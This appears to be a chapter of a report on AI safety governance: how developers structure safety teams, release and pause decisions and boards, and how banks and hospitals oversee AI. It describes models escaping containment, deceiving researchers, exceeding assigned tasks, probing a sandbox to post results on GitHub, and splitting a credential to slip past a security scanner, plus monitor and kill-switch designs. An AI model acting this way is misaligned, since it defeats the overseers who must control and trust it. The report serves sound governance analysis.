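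The *Financial Times* did not withdraw its story. But as Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, nobody disputes that separate leaders now handle separate risks. The disagreement is mostly about whether three leaders who share a boss count as a team. The Preparedness team may well have survived if a team is a group of people doing related work, but it seems to be gone if a team needs a head with no other job, unless OpenAI has appointed a successor to Scandinaro.

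Constantin concluded that no single team "now holds the whole picture". Although OpenAI could reply that Jain does, Jain also runs the rest of the safety organisation and so has to divide attention between severe risks and everyday problems such as faulty filters. If the biology and cybersecurity leaders both needed the same processors in the week before a launch, a head of preparedness could compare the two dangers and decide. Under the new arrangement Jain makes that decision, and may have less time to examine the evidence.

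Dividing the work by subject can help, though, because a biologist who works closely with the people training a model can learn more about its abilities than a generalist who oversees every kind of catastrophic risk. Whether the change made OpenAI's models more dangerous depends on how well Jain brings the three areas together, and neither the newspaper's account nor the company's denial settles that.

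### Google's move in the opposite direction

Unlike OpenAI, which was bringing safety closer to research, Google was moving one of its safety teams further away. In August 2026 Google announced internally that about 90 people working on AI responsibility would move from Google DeepMind, its main AI laboratory, to global affairs, which handles lobbying and public policy (Shopifreaks, *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team*, 2026, summarising a *Wall Street Journal* report). The team tests whether Google's models could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and studies how chatbots affect their users.

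Staff told their managers that the move would weaken their independence and narrow their view of what the teams building Gemini, Google's main family of models, were doing. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* adds that people feared the move would make threats harder to detect.

In 2024, Google used much the same concern to justify a move in the other direction. *Building for our AI future*, the company's announcement, said Google was moving responsible AI teams from its research division to DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". Google also moved other responsibility teams into a central trust and safety group, and said the changes would make responsibility clearer at every level. If being closer to model development helped those teams, Google presumably lost some of that benefit with its 2026 move.

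The new arrangement still has some advantages. Testers in global affairs no longer work under the laboratory that has to deliver Gemini, and they are closer to the people who deal with governments, which may help when a test reveals a danger that the authorities should know about. DeepMind was also becoming less independent. Engineers told Fortune (2026) that the rest of Google was gradually absorbing it after Demis Hassabis left as chief executive and Google did not name a successor.

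But a policy department has its own conflict of interest. It wants governments and the public to trust the company, so it may be willing to delay a risky model but reluctant to let anyone record how risky the model was. The team's research on chatbots and mental health could be particularly awkward, since lawmakers and people suing the company would want to read it. Google could reduce this danger by guaranteeing the team access to unreleased models and the right to publish its research. Without these guarantees, the staff's objections seem stronger than the case for the move, because testers who cannot see how a model is developing will struggle to test it well, whoever they report to.

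### Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic

Microsoft combined a central office with people spread across the company. In 2019 it set up an Office of Responsible AI on its legal and policy side. The office wrote company-wide rules and reviewed sensitive uses of AI, while "champions" in product divisions helped colleagues follow the rules. By May 2023 nearly 350 people at Microsoft worked on responsible AI, but only 129 did so full time, and the rest had other goals in their jobs as well.

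Microsoft also had an ethics and society team, which helped engineers and designers apply the office's principles to particular products. The journalists Zoë Schiffer and Casey Newton reported in March 2023 that Microsoft had closed it. The team had about 30 members in 2020 and about seven after a reorganisation in October 2022. An executive told staff at the time that Microsoft was under great pressure to get OpenAI's latest models to customers quickly, and described the cut as shifting effort to the product teams. Microsoft later laid off the remaining members as part of wider job cuts, and said it had been adding responsible AI staff elsewhere.

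Microsoft may have had more people working on responsible AI after it closed the team, but fewer who could explain what a general rule meant for a particular product. Former members of the team said that colleagues often read the central office's principles and had no idea how to apply them. A central office needs people who can explain this, but they may be easy to cut because the office and its rules remain when they leave.

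Meta went further in making product teams responsible for their own risks. In May 2025 NPR reported, based on internal documents, that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its risk reviews of new features on services such as Instagram and WhatsApp. Until then, human reviewers had done almost all of this work. In the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire and usually gets an instant decision from an AI system instead of a human review. The decision lists risks the team must address before launch, and the team itself checks that it has done so.

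Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions and that human experts would still handle new and complex ones. But the documents showed it was also considering automated reviews for AI safety and risks to young people. Zvika Krieger, a former director of responsible innovation at Meta, told NPR that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that the company mainly judges them on other things. He said some earlier self-assessments had become box-ticking exercises that missed significant risks.

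The questionnaire depends on the product team to foresee what could go wrong. Suppose Meta makes 1,000 changes and the system handles 900 of them. If it wrongly treats 2% of those as low-risk, 18 risky changes launch without a specialist seeing them. But reviewers freed from reading 900 routine forms could study the other 100 much more carefully. Meta's plan could therefore improve its reviews if it kept its experts and used them on the hard cases.

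Anthropic presents safety as everyone's job but also has separate safety research teams. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes its Interpretability team, which studies how language models work internally as a foundation for making them safe. Another research team works on alignment, and a Safeguards team deals with misuse of the company's products. The Frontier Red Team, which looks for dangerous capabilities such as hacking, was part of Anthropic's policy division in 2025, although its work was highly technical.

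After OpenAI closed its Superalignment team, both sides of an online debate about where safety staff belong cited Anthropic. One side praised it for making safety the work of the whole company, and the other noted that its interpretability researchers worked apart from the main Claude team. Both descriptions were probably fair, which suggests that a developer can make safety everyone's job and still have specialists who work only on it.

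### Embedding safety or keeping it apart

In the same debate, Dean Ball, who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional, made the best general argument for placing safety inside research. He argues that safety in a complex system has to be part of every stage of development, because an outside department can see the problems and still be unable to change anything. His example is the space shuttle. Managers ignored safety-focused staff who raised concerns about the faults that later destroyed *Challenger* and *Columbia*. Chen and Brockman made a more practical version of this argument at OpenAI in 2026, saying that safety staff should influence a model from the start.

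One of Ball's readers replied that the shuttle disasters show the danger of ignoring a safety team, not that a company is safer without one. Managers who can ignore a whole department can even more easily ignore a few safety researchers scattered among their engineers. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board interpreted the evidence the same way, so it wanted a technical authority outside the shuttle programme.

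The Columbia Accident Investigation Board is the most authoritative supporter of separate safety teams, and it had studied the accident in far more detail than Ball had. But AI developers, unlike NASA, are still working out what a separate safety team should require, and for that they need safety researchers who understand how engineers train the models. Ball's argument is therefore stronger for AI than for the shuttle, which he used as evidence for it.

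Another reader objected that Superalignment was a research team studying problems that future models might cause, not a watchdog. A separate team can justify its cost with one important discovery that busy product engineers would have missed. Ball answered that the team had behaved as though the whole company owed it an explanation. Even if it had, this is a complaint about one team's behaviour, and OpenAI could have changed the team's leaders or remit without closing it. Long-term research probably suffers most from being embedded, since there is always a model due next month that needs attention first.

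Ball's case in 2024 also rested partly on OpenAI's record of releasing very capable models without a notable safety incident. That record ended with the Hugging Face attack in July 2026. But the attack doesn't prove the other side right, because OpenAI still had a Preparedness team with its own head when it happened.

A rough calculation shows why neither side wins outright. A safety finding changes a model only if someone notices the problem, reports it, and persuades a manager to act:

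chance of a change = chance of noticing × chance of reporting × chance of action.

Suppose embedded researchers notice 80% of serious problems but report only half of them, because reporting the rest would upset their own managers. Suppose also that a separate unit notices 40% and reports all of them. If managers act on half of the reports, both arrangements fix 20% of the problems.

A developer can do better by combining the strengths of the two. If researchers work with the training team but answer to someone who isn't responsible for a launch, they might notice 80% of the problems and report 90% of those, which would raise the share fixed to 36%. But colleagues who work closely together towards the same deadline tend to become loyal to each other, whoever they answer to. A developer could limit this by rotating safety researchers between teams, though with each move they would lose some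 of the detailed knowledge that made them useful.

### Why an organisation chart is not enough

An organisation chart helps an outsider guess the first two numbers in that calculation, because it shows who works near the engineers and who decides their pay. It shows almost nothing about the third, how often managers act on reports, which can matter just as much. If managers in the example acted on 90% of reports instead of half, either of the original arrangements would also fix 36% of the problems.

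OpenAI's history shows that an organisation chart can be a misleading guide to a safety team's influence. Superalignment looked strong on paper in 2023, with a co-founder as one of its leaders and a public promise of resources, yet it struggled to get the processors it had been promised. By early August 2026 the safety organisation looked weak, with an interim head, a research executive in charge and, by one account, no Preparedness team. Yet OpenAI slowed its work on Astra that month and held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September.

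It is too early to conclude that the merger gave safety staff more influence, because OpenAI's executives had other, unusually strong reasons to be careful. The company had just suffered an embarrassing attack by its own models and was preparing to sell shares. A better test will come when the safety teams object to a release that looks harmless to everyone else.

Axios reported that Anthropic's and Meta's models had also escaped from controlled environments during internal tests, although the three companies organise safety differently. These incidents suggest that none of the three structures prevents such failures by itself. They cannot show which structure works best, because the companies may differ in how hard they test and how much they disclose.

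Outsiders would learn more from the history of particular decisions. They could ask when the safety team first saw a model, whether it had to request access to training records, what changed after it reported a problem, and what happened to people who objected to a launch. A former safety researcher who now runs a larger team is a better sign than a new vice president of safety.

Records of a safety team's objections can make the team look more influential than it is. Suppose one developer's safety team raises ten objections in a year and wins five, while another's raises two and wins both. The second team may have a higher success rate only because it has learned to object when it is sure to win. An outsider would have to compare the team's objections with its original test results to see how many problems it chose not to raise.

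## Who can stop a release or a training run

A safety team can correctly judge a model unsafe and still have no power to stop its release or training. At the leading developers, testers report to a committee or a senior officer, executives decide whether to proceed, and a board may step in afterwards.

### From test result to decision

Suppose tests at OpenAI suggest that a new model could help a novice make a known biological weapon. Under the company's Preparedness Framework, staff write one report on what the model can do and another on its safeguards. Both go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI's safety leaders. The group judges whether the model has reached a threshold and how much risk would remain with the safeguards in place, then recommends what to do. The chief executive or their delegate makes the final decision.

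The board's Safety and Security Committee can review that decision and demand more information, and the board can reverse it. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026), says the committee has the final say on new models. This is true in that the committee can stop a model, but management's decision stands unless the committee acts.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with Californian and European law, has a firmer rule. If the remaining risk is above an acceptable level, OpenAI will not release the model until added safeguards reduce it enough. Staff must also record why they consider a risk acceptable and what could later undermine their reasoning. An executive therefore can't knowingly accept an excessive risk, but can still disagree with the advisers about whether a risk is excessive. The advisers also can't block a launch by withholding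 their opinion. OpenAI's original framework, from December 2023, allowed its leaders to decide without the advisers, who had no ability to "filibuster".

Anthropic makes one executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, responsible for carrying out its safety policy. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the company's chief science officer, took the post in October 2024. Under the version of the policy that Anthropic replaced in February 2026, staff sent a report on a model's capabilities to the chief executive and the officer, who decided whether the model had crossed a threshold and whether its safeguards were good enough. Before going ahead, they told the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects most of the directors. The officer had real authority, but a co-founder is hardly an independent check on the company.

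The rewritten policy gives the board and the Trust more to do. If Anthropic wants to proceed partly because its model adds little to the danger from competitors' models, both bodies must approve, as Williams and Freund explain. Since April 2026, the Trust has also been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report, and it must approve Anthropic's choice of reviewer. Anthropic also expanded employees' channels for reporting breaches of the policy, and now lets them ask informally whether something might be a breach.

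Google DeepMind relies on councils. Under the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, when a model reached a warning level, the plan for dealing with it went to bodies such as DeepMind's AGI Safety Council or Google's Trust and Compliance Council for approval. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match people at most mental tasks.) A revision that September required a *safety case* before releasing any model that reaches a threshold. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as an organised argument, able to withstand challenge, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The "appropriate" governance body must find the case adequate, but the framework doesn't specify who decides if two councils disagree.

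| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who advises | Safety Advisory Group | Staff who assess the model, with outside experts on difficult questions | Staff who prepare the safety case |
| Who decides | Chief executive or a delegate | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, plus the board and the Trust if the case depends on competitors' models | One or more internal councils |
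| Who can overrule | Board, through its Safety and Security Committee | Board, most of whose members the Trust elects | Google's senior management and the board of its parent, Alphabet |

None of the three companies gives its testers a veto. One reasonable argument for this is that testers may not know the consequences of a delay. But it also lets an executive who has promised a launch date overrule the testers who found a fault. The testers' best protection may be a written record, because few executives would want a regulator or a court to read that they ignored a clear warning.

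### What a second reviewer adds

*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz, 1986) compares organisations in which a project needs several approvals with ones in which any one of several reviewers can approve it. Reviewers sometimes reject good projects and accept bad ones. The paper shows that the arrangement of reviewers affects which mistake is more common, even if the reviewers are equally good.

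Suppose each reviewer approves 90% of safe models and 20% of unsafe ones. If two independent reviewers must both approve a model, a safe one has an 81% chance of passing (0.9 × 0.9) and an unsafe one has a 4% chance (0.2 × 0.2). If one approval is enough, a model fails only when both reviewers reject it.

| Rule | Safe models approved | Unsafe models approved |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 90% | 20% |
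| Two independent reviewers, both must agree | 81% | 4% |
| Two independent reviewers, either is enough | 99% | 36% |
| Two reviewers, the second copies the first | 90% | 20% |

The best rule depends on how much harm each mistake does. Suppose 90 of every 100 models are safe. Requiring a second approval then stops 1.6 more of the unsafe models on average, but also holds back 8.1 more of the safe ones. That is worthwhile if releasing an unsafe model does more than about five times as much harm as holding back a safe one. If only one model in 100 is unsafe, it must do more than about 56 times as much harm. A developer could easily justify a second approval for a model that might help someone make a weapon, but perhaps not for a small change to a chatbot's tone.

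A company can end up with the "either is enough" rule by accident. If a product manager can take a model that failed one review to a different committee, or resubmit it the next week to a more sympathetic reviewer, more than a third of unsafe models will pass. A developer can prevent this by requiring a refused model to go back to the same reviewers with new evidence.

A second reviewer, in Sah and Stiglitz's sense, must approve a model before its release, so an adviser whom the chief executive can overrule doesn't count. If the chief executive always follows the advice, the adviser is in effect the only reviewer. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group makes unsafe releases much rarer only if the chief executive treats its refusals as binding and also judges each release independently.

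Independence is probably the hardest condition to meet. If each reviewer alone would approve 20% of unsafe models, three independent reviewers who all had to agree would approve fewer than 1%. But an advisory group, a chief executive and a board committee may all read reports from the same testers. If a dangerous model behaved well only because it recognised the test, all three would see the same reassuring results, and the extra approvals would add little protection. Even if the second of two reviewers copied the first only half the time, the pair would approve 12% of unsafe models instead of 4%.

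Outside evaluators could supply independent evidence if they had good access, but those who see only what a company chooses to share are partly repeating the company's own review. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* allows but doesn't require the company to consult outside evaluators. Sam Altman promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but the pilot programme that OpenAI announced in November 2026 appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

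### Three decisions at OpenAI

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT for most people. The update scored well on the usual tests, and users in a trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway, and users were soon sharing examples of the model flattering them and endorsing terrible ideas. Three days after finishing the launch, OpenAI began to withdraw the update.

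Researchers call this behaviour *sycophancy*, and OpenAI did not test for it before launch. In an account published the following month, the company admitted that it had been wrong to trust the favourable results over the testers' doubts. It promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block future launches, even if nobody could measure them precisely. The user trial was a poor second check because people who enjoy flattery will approve a model for the same fault that the testers had noticed.

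The formal approval chain would have offered little protection, because OpenAI's safety framework deals with severe harm and a flattering chatbot fell far below its thresholds. The newer *Frontier Governance Framework* covers risks such as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage. OpenAI was fortunate that it could replace the model on its own servers within about a day.

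The August 2026 pause affected training as well as release. Immediately after its models attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. Staff examined each research job before letting it resume. The company also suspended reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer while it trained smaller models to gather evidence that they behaved as intended.

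Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had never before paused parts of its development over safety, and that its framework had committed it to pausing once a model reached the Critical level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company presented the measures at a briefing as part of a general tightening of standards, not simply as a response to the attack. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had also voluntarily informed the US government that it planned to delay Astra.

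Other work continued during the pause, and a fortnight is a modest delay for a company that had been training models for years. Holding back the largest run was more serious because OpenAI gave no date for starting it. OpenAI didn't say in its announcement who had ordered the pause, so it is unclear whether the safety staff stopped the training or persuaded an executive to do so.

Anthropic did not follow, and told Axios that its safeguards prevent the kind of behaviour that might require such a pause (*OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). That claim is hard to accept without more evidence, because Anthropic's models had escaped from controlled environments during internal tests.

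In September OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. The model was expected to be much better than its predecessor at working without help. During internal tests, however, it ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks, according to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release the model, as Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*.

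This decision is the best evidence that OpenAI's release gate can stop a finished product for reasons other than how much it could help attackers. With GPT-4o, the company had let favourable results outweigh its testers' unease, but this time it gave up a commercially attractive model. The decision was easier partly because deception and unauthorised actions are more concrete than a feeling that something is off. OpenAI had also launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two other GPT-6 models the week before, so it was giving up an upgrade and still had other new models to sell.

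Saachi Jain, the interim head of safety systems, publicly explained the decision. This suggests the safety tests mattered, but it does not suggest that Jain could have stopped the launch alone.

### Stopping a run within the hour

A committee can take a week to consider a release, but somebody on duty has to be able to stop work immediately if a model may be breaking out of its test environment.

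In August 2026, OpenAI gave this power to on-call staff. When a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, OpenAI expects its safety, security and research teams to pause the activity unless they can clear the alert within 30 minutes. Staff who are still unsure by then don't have to show that the model is dangerous or get an executive's agreement before pausing.

The rule makes sense because a pause costs little and is easy to reverse. Suppose that stopping a run for three hours wastes $60,000 of computing time, while a real escape would do $20 million of damage. Pausing is then worthwhile if the alert has more than a 0.3% chance of being genuine, so the teams would be right to pause for 300 false alarms to catch one real escape.

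But people may not tolerate 300 false alarms. Researchers whose work keeps stopping will press for less sensitive detectors, and a tired engineer may declare an alert false after a quick look. The research team, one of the three that receive the alert, may badly want the run to continue. OpenAI's August announcement leaves open what happens if the research team is confident the alarm is false and the security team disagrees. The rule would be stronger if any one of the three teams could insist on a pause.

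People with the authority to stop a training run also need a working way to stop it. In September an agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, reached the internet from a training environment and ran for two and a half hours before OpenAI stopped it, according to Stan (2026) in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* apparently describes the same escape, in which a research model found a gap in the filter meant to block internet addresses and OpenAI's kill switch failed. OpenAI then paused training again.

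By November OpenAI had built a central system for stopping research work. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system connects to every research job that runs a model and halts the model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. If the system breaks down, the models stop too. This is a sensible precaution, because otherwise a model able to disable the system could keep running by doing so.

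The 35 seconds begin only when someone has decided to stop the job. Under the August rule, up to half an hour can pass before the alert and another half an hour while staff investigate it, so human judgement is now by far the slowest part. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models train without an internet connection, and that the work stops automatically, with no human decision, if monitoring detects that one has reached the internet anyway. Automatic stops suit simple, unmistakable violations. Deception of supervisors is harder to define in advance, so people will still have to decide when to stop a model for it.

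### Models in use without a release

A release gate controls when customers get a model. By then, the developer's own staff may have been using it for months, often giving it access to company code, passwords and computers.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that got around its restrictions while some staff were using it under supervision. OpenAI had built the model to work alone for very long periods, and it had already disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture. In one test, staff asked it to find a faster way to train a small language model and to report its results only on Slack. But the test was based on a public contest that told entrants to post their results on GitHub. The model spent an hour looking for a weakness in its isolated environment, found one, and posted its results on GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the entry, but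 other contestants had already seen the method and used it.

In another task, a security scanner blocked the model from using a login credential. The model split the credential into two disguised pieces and rejoined them while its program was running, so the whole credential never passed through the scanner. It told the user it was doing this to get around the scanner. Each step might have looked harmless to someone checking them one at a time.

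OpenAI's tests before deployment had missed this sort of behaviour, partly because earlier models stopped when they met an obstacle. The company paused internal access and turned the failures into new tests. It also trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks and added a monitor that checks whole sequences of actions. When OpenAI repeated some of the earlier tasks, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and staff judged what remained to be minor. OpenAI then restored limited access.

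The episode is a good argument for starting with a few closely watched users. It also exposed a weakness in who can stop a model. The new monitor can pause a session, but the user can then review what happened and let it continue. That user could be an engineer with a deadline, who has the same reason to continue as a product manager at a release gate but has no committee to consult.

The account appeared on 20 July, the same month as the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI later acknowledged that its monitoring had concentrated on internal deployments and large training runs, and had not covered every job in which a model used tools. A gate for internal use can therefore fail much as a release gate can, by covering one route but not another.

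Written rules have been slow to cover companies' internal use of their own models. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, Mowshowitz welcomed the 2023 framework's separate thresholds for releasing a model and for training it further. But most internal use is neither release nor further training. The *Frontier Governance Framework* applies mainly to models that OpenAI has released. It covers internal use only in some cases, where the concern is that a model might get around human oversight. Google DeepMind extended its safety cases in September 2025 to large internal deployments of models that could greatly accelerate AI research. Anthropic's Risk Reports also cover some models that only its own staff use.

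OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, sets out separate safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment. During research, the main protection is to confine the model. Before internal use, staff also test whether it behaves as intended, and they then monitor it closely. OpenAI wants to require safety documents for advanced training runs, but these may fall short of full safety cases. It describes full safety cases as an aspiration because each new level of capability can bring behaviour that nobody has seen before.

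The gap matters more as companies keep their best models internal. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI both had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed the strongest models could be released safely, and some staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

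Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and this seems right. Criminals can't use an internal model unless they steal it, but a model that fails the release gate can still write the company's code and help train its successor. The company then gets much of the benefit in speed without satisfying the people who control the gate.

Internal use also gets less independent scrutiny. Millions of people could see that GPT-4o had become sycophantic, and they complained within days. If an internal model misbehaves, the only people who notice may be employees who depend on it for their work and can't discuss it in public. A developer that takes internal use seriously would let someone who doesn't benefit from the model's help decide whether to allow it, and would revisit that decision when staff give the model access to new tools.

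### The board as a last resort

In November 2023, OpenAI's board tried to use its greatest power, which was to remove the chief executive. Four of its six directors voted to remove Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and any OpenAI employee who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless the directors resigned. Many of them had expected to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion. Within five days OpenAI had announced Altman's return, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him left the board.

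OpenAI's board was not trying to stop a particular model when it dismissed Altman. A law firm that investigated for the new directors concluded that their predecessors acted because they had lost trust in him, not out of concern about the safety of OpenAI's products or the pace of its work. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, has said that Altman gave the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. She has also said that the directors learned about the launch of ChatGPT in 2022 from Twitter. If so, they had no chance to stop it beforehand.

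The failed removal showed that a legal right to dismiss the chief executive gives directors much less power when employees and investors can reverse the decision. A smaller power, such as postponing one model by a month, may be easier to use. If directors gave their reasons for the delay, some staff would be annoyed, but few would resign.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release or demand extra safeguards, under terms that OpenAI agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. The committee is part of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit. Since October 2025, the Foundation has controlled the company that builds and sells OpenAI's models, and it can appoint and remove that company's directors. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, may attend the company's board meetings but is not a member of that board.

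In September 2026 Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board and the committee. While at OpenAI, Christiano helped develop one of the main methods of training language models, then left in 2021 to found a research centre that studies whether AI models might threaten their makers. On joining the board, Christiano wrote that AI companies, including OpenAI, were not on course to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. A second review is worth having if the reviewers don't simply copy management's judgement, and a director with Christiano's knowledge and views is less likely to do that.

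It is hard to tell how the committee uses its power. Kolter told the Associated Press in 2025 that it could ask for a release to be delayed until certain safeguards were ready, but declined to say whether it had ever done so, because its proceedings are confidential. 凤凰网 reported that by early September 2026 he had not commented publicly on that summer's incidents. The committee may be effective in private, since managers who expect a refusal will often fix a problem first, but outsiders cannot distinguish such a committee from one that approves everything.

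Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust works more indirectly, by electing a majority of the board. Anthropic confirmed this when it filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, and said that trustees may not directly own company stock. Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (October 2026) reports that a company belonging to the seven founders holds a single share with 50.1% of the vote on almost everything except those board seats, which will leave ordinary shareholders with almost no say. The founders lose this control only if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days.

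This protects Anthropic from investors who might want it to release models faster, and it should make it easier for the founders to defend a pause. It protects much less against the founders. If the founders wanted to release a dangerous model, the trustees could replace directors, and the board could then dismiss the chief executive. But that might take weeks or months, by which time the model could already be on sale. The Trust's newer right to approve decisions that rest on competitors' behaviour is more useful when time is short, because Anthropic can't go ahead on that basis until the trustees agree.

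The trustees might also face the kind of employee opposition that defeated OpenAI's board. Anthropic's employees have a great deal of money at stake too, and they may be more loyal to the founders than to trustees they have rarely met. The filing sets no end date for the Trust's power but allows amendments to it. When Anthropic first described the Trust in 2023, a large enough majority of shareholders could change it without the trustees' consent. If a similar provision survives, the founders' votes will matter a great deal in any attempt to change the Trust.

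Google DeepMind has no such body. Its founders spent years seeking more legal independence from Google, and *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021 that Google had ended the talks. Google's management and Alphabet's board have authority over DeepMind's councils. Larry Page and Sergey Brin, Google's founders, hold a majority of Alphabet's shareholder votes. Alphabet's directors can stop a model, but they also oversee search, advertising, YouTube and self-driving cars. They are unlikely to learn about a troubling test result unless somebody at DeepMind or Google decides to tell them.

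## How organisations that use AI divide the work

By the time a bank or hospital buys an AI system, the developer has decided to release it. The buyer decides whether to use the system, for which tasks and under whose supervision, and it can stop using it. It can't change the training data or make the developer test for another month.

A deployer's departments also want different things from the same system. Suppose a bank wants AI to judge loan applications. The lending department wants quick answers and more customers, while compliance staff want fair decisions. Security staff want to prevent leaks of customers' data, and the finance department wants lower costs. The main danger is usually many small mistakes, each harming one applicant.

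The supplier complicates this because it knows things the bank doesn't, such as what data went into the model. *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis* (Frimpong, 2026) argues that organisations remain accountable for AI systems while their vendors gain control over them. The paper offers a theory without data, but a lawsuit against Workday illustrates the problem. Workday sells software that screens job applicants, and the plaintiffs allege that it disproportionately rejected people because of age, race and disability. According to *Governing at Machine Speed* (Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi, 2026), Workday argued that it only provided software, while employers assumed that Workday was handling compliance. When both sides think this way, perhaps nobody checks for bias.

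### Banks: owners, validators and auditors

Banks have the most developed way of dividing this work, because they relied on statistical models for decades before chatbots appeared. In a typical large bank, the lending department owns its loan model, which means that it decides how to use the model and answers for the results. A separate validation group tests the model and can object to it. Internal auditors then check whether the owners and validators are doing their jobs, usually without repeating the tests. (Many companies use a similar scheme, known as the three lines, for other risks.)

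In 2011 the Federal Reserve and another US bank regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), issued guidance, known as SR 11-7, on how banks should manage their models. Its central idea was *effective challenge*, meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can find a model's weaknesses and get the bank to fix them. The regulators wrote that this depends on incentives, competence and influence. Someone who checks models but whose bonus rises with the number of loans lacks the incentive to object, and an expert whose reports the lending manager can ignore lacks influence. NASA's safety staff also lacked influence before the loss of *Columbia*. Insurers, asset managers and financial technology companies also based their own rules on SR 11-7, according to RiskTemplate (2026), a website for risk managers.

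US regulators replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) still calls for effective challenge by people with expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing to bring about changes. The regulators expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they promise not to criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if a bank manages its models so badly that it breaks the law or becomes unsafe.

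The regulators also write that the quality of validation depends on how rigorous the review is rather than on how a bank organises its risk staff. This is reasonable, since a separate group that approves everything is useless. However, an inspector can check an organisation chart much more easily than the rigour of a review. A bank that wants to save money may now find it easier to argue that a less independent review is good enough.

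Validation usually comes before a model's first use, but the guidance allows exceptions for urgent business needs. The bank should then tell the people concerned about the model's limitations and consider restricting its use or monitoring it more closely. Suppose a bank launches its loan model early but caps each loan at $5,000. If the model approves 2,000 loans and the default rate is three percentage points higher than predicted, the extra defaults cost at most $300,000. With loans of $40,000, they could cost $2.4 million. The cap lets the lending department launch early at a tolerable risk to the bank, but it doesn't help applicants whom the model wrongly rejects.

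Those applicants are also hard to find afterwards. Banks compare a model's predictions with what happened, which the guidance calls outcomes analysis. This works fairly well for approved loans, because the bank can see whether borrowers repay. A rejected applicant never gets the chance to repay, so the bank may not learn that the rejection was a mistake. The compliance staff therefore have less evidence than the lending department, even when both have full access to the records.

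Models from outside suppliers are harder to validate because the bank may not receive the code, the data or an explanation of the method. Regulators still expect the bank to understand how such a model works and to monitor its results. But if validation takes six weeks and the supplier updates the model every four, the bank will always be using a version that it has not finished checking. A contract that lets the bank postpone updates could therefore be more useful than extensive test results from the supplier.

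The 2026 guidance excludes generative AI, which produces text or images, and AI agents, because both are new and changing quickly. Banks are supposed to control these systems through their general risk management. The guidance's principles still apply to other AI models. A bank could therefore have detailed federal guidance for a model that estimates a loan applicant's chance of default, but none of this kind for a chatbot that helps the applicant fill in the form.

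An opinion piece in American Banker complained that this leaves bankers to sort out AI agents by themselves. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin issued with the guidance, said the regulators would soon ask for information about banks' use of generative and agentic AI. In July, *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), by the consultancy CRA, still described that request as planned.

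A bank is free to apply effective challenge to a chatbot in the meantime, though the testing is harder. The bank can compare a loan model's output with later repayments, but a chatbot may give bad advice on almost any subject, and the customer may never complain.

### A hospital committee

Hospitals have a similar problem, because the doctors who want a new tool may not be the best people to judge whether it works. At Duke Health, a hospital group in North Carolina, a central committee has reviewed algorithms used in patient care since 2021. The committee, Algorithm-Based Clinical Decision Support Oversight, draws on clinicians, data scientists and specialists in health computing.

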